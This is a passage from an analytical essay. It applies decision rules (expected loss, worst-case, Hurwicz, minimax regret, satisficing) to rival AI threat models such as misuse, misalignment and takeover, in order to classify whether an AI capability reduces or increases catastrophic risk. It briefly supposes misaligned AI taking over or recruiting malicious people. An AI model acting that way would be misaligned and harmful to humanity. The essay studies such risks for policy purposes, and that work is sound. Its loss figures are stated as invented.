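An average also doesn't show how widely outcomes vary. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, though hardly anyone would treat them as equivalent. In the loss table, losses range from 8 to 76 for holding back and from 28 to 60 for advancing. If every catastrophe is equally severe, the narrower range for advancing is no reason for someone who dislikes large losses to prefer it, because each option ends in either catastrophe or no catastrophe. Such a person also has no reason to care whether a 4.4% chance of catastrophe is a known 4.4% or an average of 2.8%, 6% and 3.6%. Only someone who is ambiguity averse, meaning that they dislike not knowing the probabilities themselves, would care, and expected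 loss doesn't account for that dislike.

The rule also has a practical argument in its favor. Over many similar and independent gambles, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value, so the rule works well in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people make many important choices only once or a few times, and that the outcomes of repeated choices may not be independent. Both objections are serious for AI capabilities. Extinction would leave no later choices to average over. A funder who classified a hundred capabilities would not be making a hundred independent gambles, because if misalignment is the right account of the danger, it is right for all of them.

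Finally, the rule needs credences, which a decision-maker may have no good way to choose. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, raise this problem for missing data, such as the incomes of people who don't answer a survey question. Statisticians sometimes assign probabilities to different assumptions about those people, but Dominitz and Manski say these probabilities commonly have little credible basis, and call the resulting precision "incredible certitude". The same criticism applies to a margin of 0.8 points that depends on credences of 0.2 and 0.4, since a small shift in credence would reverse it. But it doesn't show that another rule is better. Dominitz and Manski think that once a decision-maker has discarded dominated options, there are reasonable ways to choose among the rest but no best way.

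### Rival threat models and simultaneous dangers

The calculation above assumes that exactly one of the threat models is right. Expected value theory requires this of the columns in its tables, as with rain and no rain. Misuse, misalignment and structural catastrophe don't obviously fit, because the world could contain terrorists, disobedient AI systems and reckless competition all at once.

Suppose that all three dangers are certainly real, and that each contributes the loss in its column regardless of the others. The losses then add up:

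| Option | Exactly one threat model is right | All three dangers are real |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 44.0 | 124 |
| Hold back | 44.8 | 116 |
| Audited access | 42.4 | 113 |

Holding back now beats advancing by 8 points, so the capability becomes risk-increasing even though the losses haven't changed. Audited access is still the best option. Adding the three dangers together slightly overstates the total if every catastrophe means extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once. Treating them as independent chances of extinction gives about 119, 113 and 109, in the same order.

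The classification reverses because the probability that each danger is real has risen to 1, from 0.2 for misuse and 0.4 each for misalignment and structural catastrophe. That multiplies the weight on misuse by 5 and the other two weights by only 2.5, and misuse is where advancing the capability does the most harm. Overlap between the dangers doesn't cause the reversal by itself. If someone keeps the original probabilities but allows any combination of the dangers to be real, and the losses add, the expected losses are still 44.0, 44.8 and 42.4, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

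It is therefore a mistake to treat a danger's share of someone's worry as the probability that the danger is real. A person might be sure that all three dangers are real but give misuse only 20% when asked to divide 100% among them, because misalignment frightens them more. Entering that 20% in the table as a credence would treat misuse as probably not real. Answers to surveys like Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's are easy to misread in this way.

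Even a modest chance that all three dangers are real can change the classification. If we add a fourth column for that case, with losses of 124, 116 and 113 and a credence of 0.1, and reduce the other credences in proportion, the expected losses become 52.0 for advance, 51.9 for hold back and 49.5 for audited access. That makes the capability risk-increasing, by a margin of about 0.1.

The rival reading fits threat models that make incompatible claims about the same fact, such as how easy advanced AI will be to steer without special effort. The harder it is to steer, the more serious the danger of misalignment, and the less misuse matters, because people who want to do harm have a worse tool. The simultaneous reading fits dangers with separate causes. The number of people who want to build a biological weapon, for example, doesn't depend on whether training gives AI systems unintended aims.

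You can test whether two threat models are rivals by asking whether learning that one danger is real would make you less confident in the other. Of the three threat models here, misuse and misalignment are probably partial rivals because of steerability, while structural catastrophe is probably compatible with either. A table for a real decision should therefore include columns for combinations of threats and allow for interactions between them, which simple addition ignores. The total would be too low if a misaligned system recruited malicious people, as Shah and colleagues imagine, and too high if an AI takeover came first and left no governments for anyone to corrupt. The running example treats the threat models as rivals because that is simpler, but this makes its classification less secure.

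### How severity enters

Severity puts different catastrophes on one scale. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that severity scales can measure deaths, injuries or economic damage, and that some only sort outcomes into categories such as "severe". Such categories can't be averaged, because averaging requires a figure for how many times worse one outcome is than another.

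If severity means deaths among people now alive, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and from which civilisation recovered, would be a tenth as severe as extinction. Someone who also cares about future people would rate it as much less than a tenth as severe, because extinction prevents all future lives and a recoverable disaster prevents relatively few. Others think that failing to create a life harms nobody, and would stay closer to a tenth. These people may agree about what each disaster would do, so better forecasts can't settle their disagreement.

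The choice can matter a lot. In the table, advancing the capability adds 20 points under misuse. If the disasters caused by misuse were all recoverable and a tenth as severe as the table assumes, but just as probable, advancing the capability would add only 2 points.

Lasting loss of self-government, for example under a permanent worldwide dictatorship, is harder to place on the scale. It might kill few people, so a scale that counted only deaths would give it almost no severity. But it resembles extinction because humanity never recovers, and a regime that lasted for thousands of years could rule over more people than are alive today. However, many lives under dictatorships are worth living, and extinction would prevent those too. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how long a regime with obedient AI could survive, and partly about how bad each year of it would be, which is a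 value judgement. The Delphi researchers considered equivalents for authoritarian lock-in that differed by a factor of 100.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach gives such judgements a precise meaning. If you think lasting loss of self-government is half as bad as extinction, you should be indifferent between accepting that loss for certain and tossing a coin between extinction and no catastrophe. Few people could confidently say what odds would make them indifferent, but anyone who puts both outcomes in the same loss table has implicitly chosen those odds.

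Koessler and colleagues observe that criteria for acceptable risk can reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely state. Loss tables can hide these viewpoints, since the 36 points for structural catastrophe look the same whether they come from a high probability or a high severity. Decision-makers can avoid this by keeping probabilities and severities in separate tables and multiplying them only at the end, so that someone who accepts the forecasts but rejects the value judgments can replace only the severities.

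### Improbable threat models with enormous losses

A threat model with any credence above zero can decide the classification if the loss under it is large enough. On the table's scale, two options can differ by at most 1,000 points under one threat model, so a threat model with a credence of one in a million can move the result by at most 0.001 points. But the 1,000-point limit is itself a judgement about severity. Suppose someone thinks that suffering on an enormous scale could be a thousand times worse than extinction. They give a credence of one in a million to a threat model on which advancing the capability guarantees such suffering and holding back prevents it. This adds 1 point to the expected loss of advancing, which is enough to make the capability risk-increasing even though the person almost certainly rejects that threat model.

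Somebody else could propose an equally improbable threat model with the opposite effect. The two would cancel out only if their credences and losses matched almost exactly, and nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million credence that precisely.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that abandoning expected value doesn't solve the problem. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, and each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

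A reckless theory implies that the whole sequence of swaps is worth making, even though it trades something good and certain for a minuscule chance of something enormous. A timid theory implies that at least one swap is not worth making, so a slight fall in probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. The only way to avoid both is to deny transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the previous one, but the last is not better than the first. The same problem arises for losses, where a reckless theory implies that it is worth accepting a certain disaster to remove a minuscule chance of a sufficiently worse one.

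Limiting severity, as the loss table does, is the simplest way to avoid being reckless, but it makes the rule timid. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get, because each additional year of a bad life does not seem to matter less than the one before. Limits also make decisions depend on events that nobody can affect. If the value of good things had an upper limit, and enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would have trivial value. The same reasoning applies to a limit on bad things.

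They also give a step-by-step argument against timidity. A timid theory might hold that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. The argument starts with the 10% chance and changes the rescue mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% failure rate, and saves 999 when it fails. This is clearly an improvement. The next change, which saves 100,000 lives normally and 998 on failure, is also clearly an improvement. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and saves nobody otherwise. If every step is an improvement, the final mechanism is better than the original 10% chance, so the timid theory is wrong.

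Limiting severity might not be enough in a close case. Suppose the fourth threat model has a credence of one in a thousand, and that under it, advancing guarantees a catastrophe of full severity while holding back prevents one. That also adds about 1 point to the expected loss of advancing, which is enough to reverse the classification.

Risk aversion doesn't help here, because it normally means giving extra weight to bad outcomes. According to Beckstead and Thomas, avoiding recklessness about losses within expected utility theory would require extreme risk-seeking when the losses are large.

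Another reply is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold. But that probability depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities. Misuse as a whole has a credence of 0.2, while a threat model that specified the attacker, the pathogen and the month could fall below any threshold. Someone who listed only such detailed threat models would ignore them all, and so ignore misuse entirely.

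Beckstead and Thomas offer a repaired version called tail discounting. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and uses those at the extreme ends only to break ties. It groups very bad outcomes together, so dividing them more finely makes no difference. But they think it leads to an especially implausible form of timidity. With a 5% threshold, for example, it would use the 4.4% chance of extinction from advancing the capability only to break ties.

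These replies all have serious drawbacks, but the objection is mainly a problem when people add threat models to the list and have no way to tell whether the right credence is one in a thousand or one in a billion. It has little force against threat models with credences of 0.2 or 0.4. Nor is it a reason to distrust every small probability, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

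### A central bank with three models

An improbable model can also control a decision in more ordinary circumstances. In *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* (2004, published in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* in 2005), Cogley and Sargent asked why US inflation stayed high until the early 1980s when evidence from the early 1970s already supported reducing it. They built a simulated central bank rather than studying the Federal Reserve's records. They gave it the real quarterly figures for inflation and unemployment from 1960 to 2002 and had it weigh three models of how the two are related.

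In the Samuelson–Solow model, a country can permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the Solow–Tobin model, the reduction is only temporary. In the Lucas–Sargent model, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so predictably high inflation doesn't lower it and the best policy is zero inflation. These models are rivals because they make incompatible claims about the same economy. Every quarter, the simulated bank used new data to revise its credence in each model. It then chose the policy with the smallest expected loss, counting both inflation and unemployment as losses.

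The bank began with a credence of 0.98 in the Samuelson–Solow model and 0.01 in each of the others, which economists had not yet developed in 1960. In the early 1970s, inflation and unemployment both rose, contrary to the Samuelson–Solow model, and within five years the bank's credence in it had fallen almost to zero. Its credence in the Lucas–Sargent model reached about 0.5 by 1973 and almost 1 by 1975. The bank nevertheless refused to aim for zero inflation, and during the 1970s it often chose an inflation rate even higher than the actual one.

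In both of the models that the bank considered improbable, suddenly moving to zero inflation would have caused unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. For most of the period before 1985, at least one of them implied that the loss would be infinite, because unemployment would spiral faster than the bank discounted the future. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any credence above zero. The bank therefore followed the policy implied by the Solow–Tobin model while that model predicted disaster, and later switched to the policy implied by the Samuelson–Solow model when that one did.

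When Cogley and Sargent raised the initial credence in the Solow–Tobin model from 0.01 to 0.6, the recommended inflation for the 1970s hardly changed. The bank moved closer to zero inflation when the predicted harm shrank, even though it had become less confident in the Lucas–Sargent model. By the 1990s, new estimates of the same two models implied that zero inflation would raise unemployment by only a few percentage points.

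The effect is so strong because the losses are infinite. If losses were capped at 1,000 points, a threat model with a credence of 0.01 could shift the comparison by at most 10 points, which would still be more than enough to reverse the classification of faithful instruction-following.

Cogley and Sargent also warn that a bank that kept adding exotic models could become paralysed, because every policy might lead to an infinite loss under at least one of them. One remedy they mention is Occam's window, which drops any model whose probability falls below a threshold, but which models it drops again depends on how finely one divides them up. The danger of paralysis may be greater with AI, since anyone can describe a new threat model and there are no quarterly figures on AI catastrophes to lower its credence.

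The predicted disaster also depended on whether Cogley and Sargent estimated the Samuelson–Solow and Solow–Tobin models by using unemployment to explain inflation or inflation to explain unemployment. With the first method, the estimated cost of reducing inflation by one percentage point for two years was roughly a quarter to three-fifths of a year's GDP. With the second, it was close to zero, and those versions fitted the data competitively. An infinite or enormous loss in an improbable model therefore deserves at least as much checking as the credence in that model, although people have little incentive to check a model they hardly believe.

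The simulation shows that a cautious bank could have produced the high inflation of the 1970s by averaging over models, but it doesn't show that officials reasoned this way. Other economists blame the Federal Reserve for being slow to notice that the underlying rate of unemployment had risen, and Cogley and Sargent think there is some truth in that. Leading policy economists writing in 1978 also gave high probability to models like Samuelson–Solow and Solow–Tobin. One of them, Arthur Okun, estimated that reducing inflation by one point through a recession would cost about $200 billion, roughly 10% of GDP. If officials agreed with him, they kept inflation high because of models they thought were probably right.

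## What do worst-case and regret rules decide?

Decision theorists who see no sound basis for choosing credences often prefer rules that use only the losses. The two best known, the worst-case rule and minimax regret, classify faithful instruction-following in opposite ways.

### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, people can list what might happen but can't say how likely each possibility is. This is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of an urn of 250 balls. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one, but you aren't told how many there are of each.

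Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that this is a special situation, because you will either play or refuse, and an observer can treat your choice as if it came from a probability. Sunstein answers that he could infer probabilities the same way from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Consulting an AI system is unlikely to provide one. Pilditch (2024) argues in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that deep uncertainty limits the accuracy of machines as well as people.

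Treating every possibility as equally likely, which Sunstein calls arbitrary, makes the classification depend on how the threat models are divided. In the loss table, a credence of one third in each threat model gives an expected loss of 41.3 points for advance and 38.7 for hold back, so the capability is risk-increasing. Misalignment could instead be divided into a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control, with the same losses for both. With a credence of one quarter in each of the four threat models, the expected losses become 46 and 48, and the capability is risk-reducing.

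The statistician Abraham Wald made the worst-case rule prominent in a 1950 book. As Dominitz and Manski recount, Leonard Savage reviewed the book a year later, objected to the rule's pessimism and suggested minimax regret instead. But in a 1954 book, Savage gave the best-known argument that a rational person acts as if they had a probability for everything. In a later edition of that book, Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statisticians who define probability by long-run frequency. Manski is a more consistent supporter of minimax regret, which he defends because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one.

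### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule selects the option whose largest loss is smallest. Economists usually state it in terms of gains and call it maximin. In the running example, the largest losses are 60 points for advance, 76 for hold back and 66 for audited access, so the rule selects advance and classifies the capability as risk-reducing.

All three of those losses come from the misalignment column. The rule therefore leads to the same choice as being certain that misalignment is the right threat model, although its appeal was that it required no such opinion. The 20 points that advancing adds under misuse don't affect the choice.

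"Worst case" here means the worst threat model, not the worst outcome. Someone who also distrusted the probabilities used to calculate each loss would have to compare worst outcomes instead. If every option leaves some chance of extinction, the worst outcome is 1,000 points in every row, and comparing worst outcomes doesn't distinguish the options. So the worst-case rule is only useful to people who trust the estimates within each threat model much more than they trust any weighting of the threat models.

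A cautious rule favours withholding a capability only if withholding has the milder worst case. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. Withholding faithful instruction-following has the largest loss in the table, under misalignment, so a cautious rule favours releasing it. This may be surprising, because people tend to associate caution with holding back, as doing nothing is safe in many familiar cases.

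The same problem affects the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may restrict an activity before anyone has proved that it is harmful. Its strong form requires whoever creates a possible risk to prove that the risk is small. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk. In the example, the strong form would forbid advancing the capability, because of the risk of misuse, and also forbid holding it back, because of the risk of misalignment. It would forbid audited access too, because under misuse that option has a larger loss than holding back, and under misalignment it has a larger loss than advancing.

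Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrower version that supports precautions against worst cases when the possible outcomes are catastrophic, partly because people underestimate the expected harm of such outcomes and partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. These are good reasons for acting on AI risk, but they don't identify which choice is the precaution when releasing a capability and withholding it could each lead to catastrophe.

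Sunstein has also become less enthusiastic about the worst-case rule. His earlier book *Laws of Fear* called it appealing whenever probabilities are missing. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. His 2024 paper gives a reason to be wary of the rule when there are many dangers. A society might face 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 1,000 lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it followed the rule, it might spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the lesser hazards.

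The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice made the rule famous outside statistics, restricted it to special circumstances. He thought it most plausible when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and would also find the worst outcomes of the other options almost impossible to accept. Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the feared outcome must be realistic. Even if we grant that no credences are available, the running example doesn't meet Rawls's conditions. Someone who chooses advance is guaranteed a loss of no more than 60 points but gives up the chance of a loss of only 8, and that difference is hard to dismiss when the points are chances of extinction. If a loss of 76 points is unacceptable, a loss of 60 probably is too.

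Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what one would lose by avoiding it. These questions are rough, but they don't require probabilities and they use the whole table. Choosing advance over audited access lowers the largest loss by 6 points, from 66 to 60, but raises the loss under misuse by 14. Unless the points between 60 and 66 matter far more than the others, the answers favour audited access.

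He rejects the standard criticism that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow the rule. That criticism relies on outcomes with known probabilities, such as a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and under deep uncertainty the probabilities aren't known. It regains some force if people know that a probability lies within narrow bounds. For example, it would seem strange to let a threat model decide everything if people were sure that the credence in it was below 1%.

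A threat model can determine the worst-case rule's choice even when the options' losses barely differ under it. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a disaster scenario in which every option does badly. Suppose the table had a fourth threat model, under which catastrophe is nearly inevitable, with a loss of 899 points for hold back and 900 for the other two options. The worst-case rule would choose hold back because of that one-point difference and ignore differences of 16 and 20 points elsewhere in the table. The simulated central bank made a similar error while averaging, when it let improbable models with infinite losses control its policy. The worst-case rule makes this error even when all the losses are modest, because it compares only each option's largest loss.

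### Hurwicz's mixture

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its largest and smallest loss. If *a* is the weight on the worst case, the scores are:

- advance: 60*a* + 28(1 − *a*) = 28 + 32*a*
- hold back: 76*a* + 8(1 − *a*) = 8 + 68*a*
- audited access: 66*a* + 14(1 − *a*) = 14 + 52*a*

The rule chooses the option with the lowest score. Advance scores lower than hold back when *a* is above 20/36, or about 0.56, so the capability is risk-reducing above that value and risk-increasing below it. When audited access is also an option, hold back is best if *a* is below 0.375, audited access is best between 0.375 and 0.7, and advance is best above 0.7.

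This reverses the usual picture of optimists and pessimists. A complete optimist, who looks only at the best case, withholds the capability because the loss from withholding could be as low as 8 points, while a complete pessimist releases it.

In this table, Hurwicz's weight *a* has the same effect as a credence in misalignment, although it is meant to express temperament rather than belief. Every option has its smallest loss under misuse and its largest under misalignment, so the rule gives the same answers as averaging with credence *a* in misalignment, the rest in misuse and none in structural catastrophe. A decision-maker who couldn't defend a credence of 0.56 in misalignment would probably find it no easier to defend 0.56 as a degree of pessimism. The rule also ignores differences in the structural column, however large, as long as each option's structural loss stays between its other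 two.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret under a threat model is its loss minus the smallest loss available under that model. If the misuse model is correct, the best option is to hold the capability back, with a loss of 8. Advancing it has a loss of 28, so its regret is 20. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across the threat models is smallest.

| Option | Regret under misuse | Regret under misalignment | Regret under structural | Largest regret | Largest loss |
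|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 20 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 60 |
| Hold back | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 76 |
| Audited access | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 66 |

Audited access has the lowest maximum regret by a wide margin. Of the other two options, holding back ranks above advancing, so minimax regret classifies the capability as risk-increasing. With the same losses, the worst-case rule classified it as risk-reducing.

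The two rules disagree because one compares levels of loss and the other compares differences. Misalignment has the highest losses in the table whatever developers do, so it determines the worst-case rule's choice. But developers can't prevent most of that loss, since advancing the capability only reduces it from 76 to 60. The losses under misuse are much lower, but the choice affects them more, with advancing the capability raising the loss from 8 to 28. That 20-point difference is larger than the 16-point difference under misalignment, so misuse determines the choice under minimax regret.

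There is a good argument for looking at the differences between options within each scenario, as regret does. Anderson and Zachary work on planning energy systems, where a scenario often includes costs that the planner can't influence. If British homes switch to hydrogen heating, for example, somebody will have to pay for hydrogen pipes, whatever the planner decides about power stations. Under the worst-case rule, those costs could still determine how many power stations to build. Regret subtracts them, so they don't affect the decision. In the previous example's near-inevitable catastrophe, no option has a regret of more than 1 point, and the choice stays the same.

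Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules in a simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. This improvement of about 4% is modest, and results from random costs are a weak guide to any particular table.

Expected loss also depends on differences between options, so subtracting the same amount from a whole column never changes how it ranks them. But expected loss weights each difference by a credence, so the 16 points under misalignment outweighed the 20 under misuse, while minimax regret compares the differences without weighting them.

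### Adding an option that nobody chooses

An option's regret depends on what else is available. So under minimax regret, unlike the other rules, adding an option can change how the existing options rank, even if nobody would choose the new one.

Suppose developers have a fourth option, open release, in which they publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone could then run the model, alter it and remove its restrictions. Let the losses from open release be 70 points under misuse, 54 under misalignment and 36 under structural catastrophe. These figures are invented, like the others, and are based on the assumptions that malicious users benefit greatly and that obedient systems spread further than under ordinary release.

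None of the rules chooses open release. Its expected loss is 50 points, its largest loss is 70, and advance has a better score under Hurwicz's rule at every weight. But adding it lowers the smallest loss under misalignment from 60 to 54, which raises every other option's regret there by 6.

| Option | Largest regret among three options | Largest regret with open release added |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 20 | 20 |
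| Hold back | 16 | 22 |
| Audited access | 6 | 12 |
| Open release | not available | 62 |

Advance now ranks above hold back. Faithful instruction-following is now classified as risk-reducing instead of risk-increasing because of an option that everyone rejects, even though no one has changed their beliefs about advancing the capability or holding it back. Audited access is still the best choice, so only a developer who can't run audits would act differently, releasing the capability instead of holding it back.

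This violates a condition that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected loss, the worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule all satisfy it, because they score each option from its own row. Minimax regret can also produce a cycle when people compare options in pairs. Suppose option A has losses of 3, 3 and 0 under three threat models, option B has losses of 1, 4 and 1, and option C has losses of 2, 2 and 2. In pairwise comparisons, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The running example has no such cycle, because audited access beats both of the other options.

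Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the only one with the smallest loss in some scenario, somebody can always design an extra option that makes minimax regret choose it. They are concerned with firms that bid for public contracts, but the same trick would work here. If the supporters of open release claimed that its loss under misalignment was 44 points instead of 54, the largest regrets would be 20 for advance, 22 for audited access and 32 for hold back. The rule would then choose advance, as those supporters intended, even though the claim had persuaded nobody to publish the weights.

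They also prove that, with three or more options, any reasonably smooth rule based on regrets either violates the independence condition or amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best makes the rule harder to manipulate, but in this example adding open release still reverses the ranking of the other two options. The largest regret is then 14 for advance and 10 for hold back without open release, and 7 for advance and 13 for hold back with it.

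Defenders of minimax regret reply that the independence condition is too strict for a rule meant to measure missed opportunities. The economist Jörg Stoye replaced it with weaker conditions that, together with several others, only minimax regret satisfies. Under one of them, a new option may not change the choice between existing ones if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. Open release reversed the order only because it beats every other option under misalignment. If its loss there had been 60 points or more, the regrets would have stayed at 20 and 16. On this view, open release is relevant because it shows how much lower the loss under misalignment could have been, and so how much a developer gives up by holding the capability back.

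The reply is more convincing for actions than for labels. A developer deciding what to do next month has a definite set of options, and may reasonably care how far its choice falls short of the best one available. A classification is supposed to be useful to many people, including funders, regulators and rival developers, who have different options. If the same capability is risk-reducing for a company that could publish its weights and risk-increasing for one that couldn't, the label no longer describes the capability.

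### Six climate models and seven discount rates

Economists have applied minimax regret to rival models of the climate, which is probably the closest published parallel to rival threat models. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, used six models, the most sensitive of which predicts about 55% more warming from the same emissions than the least sensitive. Climate scientists often take a weighted average of such models, but DeCanio and colleagues think the weights have no good basis. Equal weights assume that the models are equally credible. Models could instead be weighted by how well they reproduce past data, but nobody has shown that a model that does this well will also predict the future climate well.

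They combined this with a second disagreement, about the discount rate, which determines how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. A lower rate favours cutting emissions faster. Economists differ about the rate partly because they expect different economic growth and partly because they disagree about what people today owe later generations. The study allowed seven rates, from 1% to 7%.

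Six models and seven rates make 42 possible states of the world. For each state, DeCanio and colleagues calculated the path of emission cuts that would minimise the total cost of the cuts and of climate damage. Those 42 paths, plus doing nothing, gave them 43 options. They then calculated how much worse each option would be in each state than the best option for that state, and repeated this for nine combinations of assumptions about the cost of cuts and of damage.

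Under minimax regret, the chosen policy in all nine cases was based on a 2% discount rate and one of the three most sensitive climate models. With the middle cost assumptions, its cost would exceed that of the best policy for the true state by at most 0.27% of the present value of future world output. That excess could reach 0.51% for a policy based on the same climate model and a 1% rate, 5.1% with a 7% rate, and 44% for doing nothing. In seven of the nine cases, the chosen policy kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model was right. In the other two, which both assumed that cutting emissions was expensive, warming peaked at about 2.2°C and 2.7°C under that model.

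DeCanio and colleagues recommend the rule partly as a way to build consensus, because someone certain of any one of the 42 states would think the chosen policy at most 0.27% worse than the ideal. Audited access has a similar advantage. Someone convinced by any one of the three threat models would think it at most 6 points worse than their favourite option, whereas advance and hold back would each seem 16 or 20 points worse to someone.

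The answer of 2% depends on judgement more than its appearance in all nine cases suggests. The largest possible regrets come from cutting too little in a world where the right rate is 1%, so the lowest rate on the list strongly influences the answer. If we remove the 1% states and keep the study's printed regrets for its middle assumptions, the rule chooses 3% instead. Some people argue for a rate of zero, but DeCanio and colleagues couldn't include it because their equations have no solution there. They also acknowledge that their model is simple and that they held some uncertain things fixed, such as how emissions would develop without any climate policy.

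The study could also calculate each loss from equations for emissions, temperature and cost, leaving the inputs open to debate. Nobody has such equations for AI, so the losses in a table of AI threat models would rest entirely on judgement.

### Planning power lines

Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which reinforcements to the electricity network to begin. Planners like it because its clear procedure helps protect them from accusations of favouring a particular firm, and because they don't have to publish a probability for every future.

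Anderson and Zachary mainly object that a few scenarios determine the decision. If a planner must choose a single quantity, such as how much capacity to build, and the costs behave regularly, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner has prepared. Planners avoid choosing probabilities arbitrarily, but their choice of scenarios is similarly arbitrary. In the running example, the largest regrets all come from misuse and misalignment, so removing structural catastrophe from the table would change none of them.

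Dominitz and Manski think intelligence matters most in a decision when choosing the scenarios. A list can be too short because its author is wrongly sure of something, or too long because its author ignores what people know. Averaging gives some protection against a list that is too long, since a far-fetched threat model with moderate losses gets a low credence and has little effect on the result. Worst-case and regret rules don't discount a threat model for being unlikely. Whoever decides which threat models are credible enough to list is, in effect, choosing between giving each one zero credence and allowing it to possibly determine the classification by itself.

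These rules can also give different answers for several projects together than for each one separately. Anderson and Zachary imagine two identical projects and two scenarios. Going ahead with a project costs 3 in one scenario, and failing to go ahead costs 4 in the other. Considered alone, each project should go ahead under the worst-case rule, because 3 is less than 4. Considered together, the highest possible cost is 8 for neither project, 6 for both and 4 for just one, so the rule approves one project but gives no basis for choosing which. Minimax regret gives the same results here. Minimizing expected cost never creates this inconsistency when the projects' costs simply add up.

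In another of their examples, minimax regret approves only project Y when projects X, Y and Z are all possible, but approves both X and Y when Z is not possible. This should worry anyone who wants to classify AI capabilities one at a time, because a funder who applied either rule to each capability separately could approve a set of projects that the same rule would reject as a whole.

### Robust satisficing

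Another response to deep uncertainty, robust satisficing, is to look for an option that is acceptable under many models rather than the best one. The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on something good enough. Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) take a related approach to investment in *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making*. They warn that planning with the wrong probabilities leads to failure, so they test decisions against a range of plausible futures and leave room to adapt at later stages.

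To apply robust satisficing to the running example, a decision-maker sets a limit on loss under each threat model. If the limits are 15 points for misuse, 70 for misalignment and 35 for structural catastrophe, audited access meets all three, with losses of 14, 66 and 33. Hold back exceeds the limit for misalignment, and advance exceeds the other two. If we rank options by how many limits they meet, hold back beats advance and the capability is risk-increasing. If the limits for misuse and structural catastrophe are instead 30 and 40, advance meets all three, hold back still exceeds one, and the capability is risk-reducing.

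The limits therefore play the role that credences play in an average, and they need as much justification. They may be easier to discuss, because asking the public how much risk from misuse it would tolerate is more natural for a regulator than asking how likely it is that misuse is the right account of the danger. But a limit can separate options with nearly equal losses, and it ignores how far a loss exceeds it. An option with a loss of 15 passes and one with a loss of 16 fails, yet the method treats a loss of 16 the same as a loss of 600.

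Robust satisficing is also closely related to the two rules it is meant to replace. If the decision-maker sets one limit for all threat models and lowers it until only one option meets it everywhere, that option is advance, at 60 points, which the worst-case rule also chooses. Doing the same with a limit on regret leaves audited access, at 6 points. The method differs from the two rules in practice only if the decision-maker stops lowering the limit while several options still pass, and chooses among those on other grounds.

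One such ground is the average. Sunstein cites experiments in which people chose how a society should distribute income. Most wanted the highest average income, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. The equivalent for the loss table is to reject every option whose loss exceeds some limit under any threat model, then choose the option with the smallest expected loss from the rest. A limit of 70 points rules out hold back, and audited access then has a smaller expected loss than advance (42.4 points against 44.0). This rule uses the credences again, but they can no longer lead to an option whose loss exceeds the limit under any listed threat model.

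## What happens if threat models vote or bargain?

Averaging, the worst-case rule and minimax regret are all ways for one person to weigh several possibilities. Another approach is to imagine several people, each certain of a different threat model, who have to choose one action together. Moral philosophers have developed this approach most fully, for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The applications to threat models below extend their work, and methods made for disputes about values may not suit disputes about facts.

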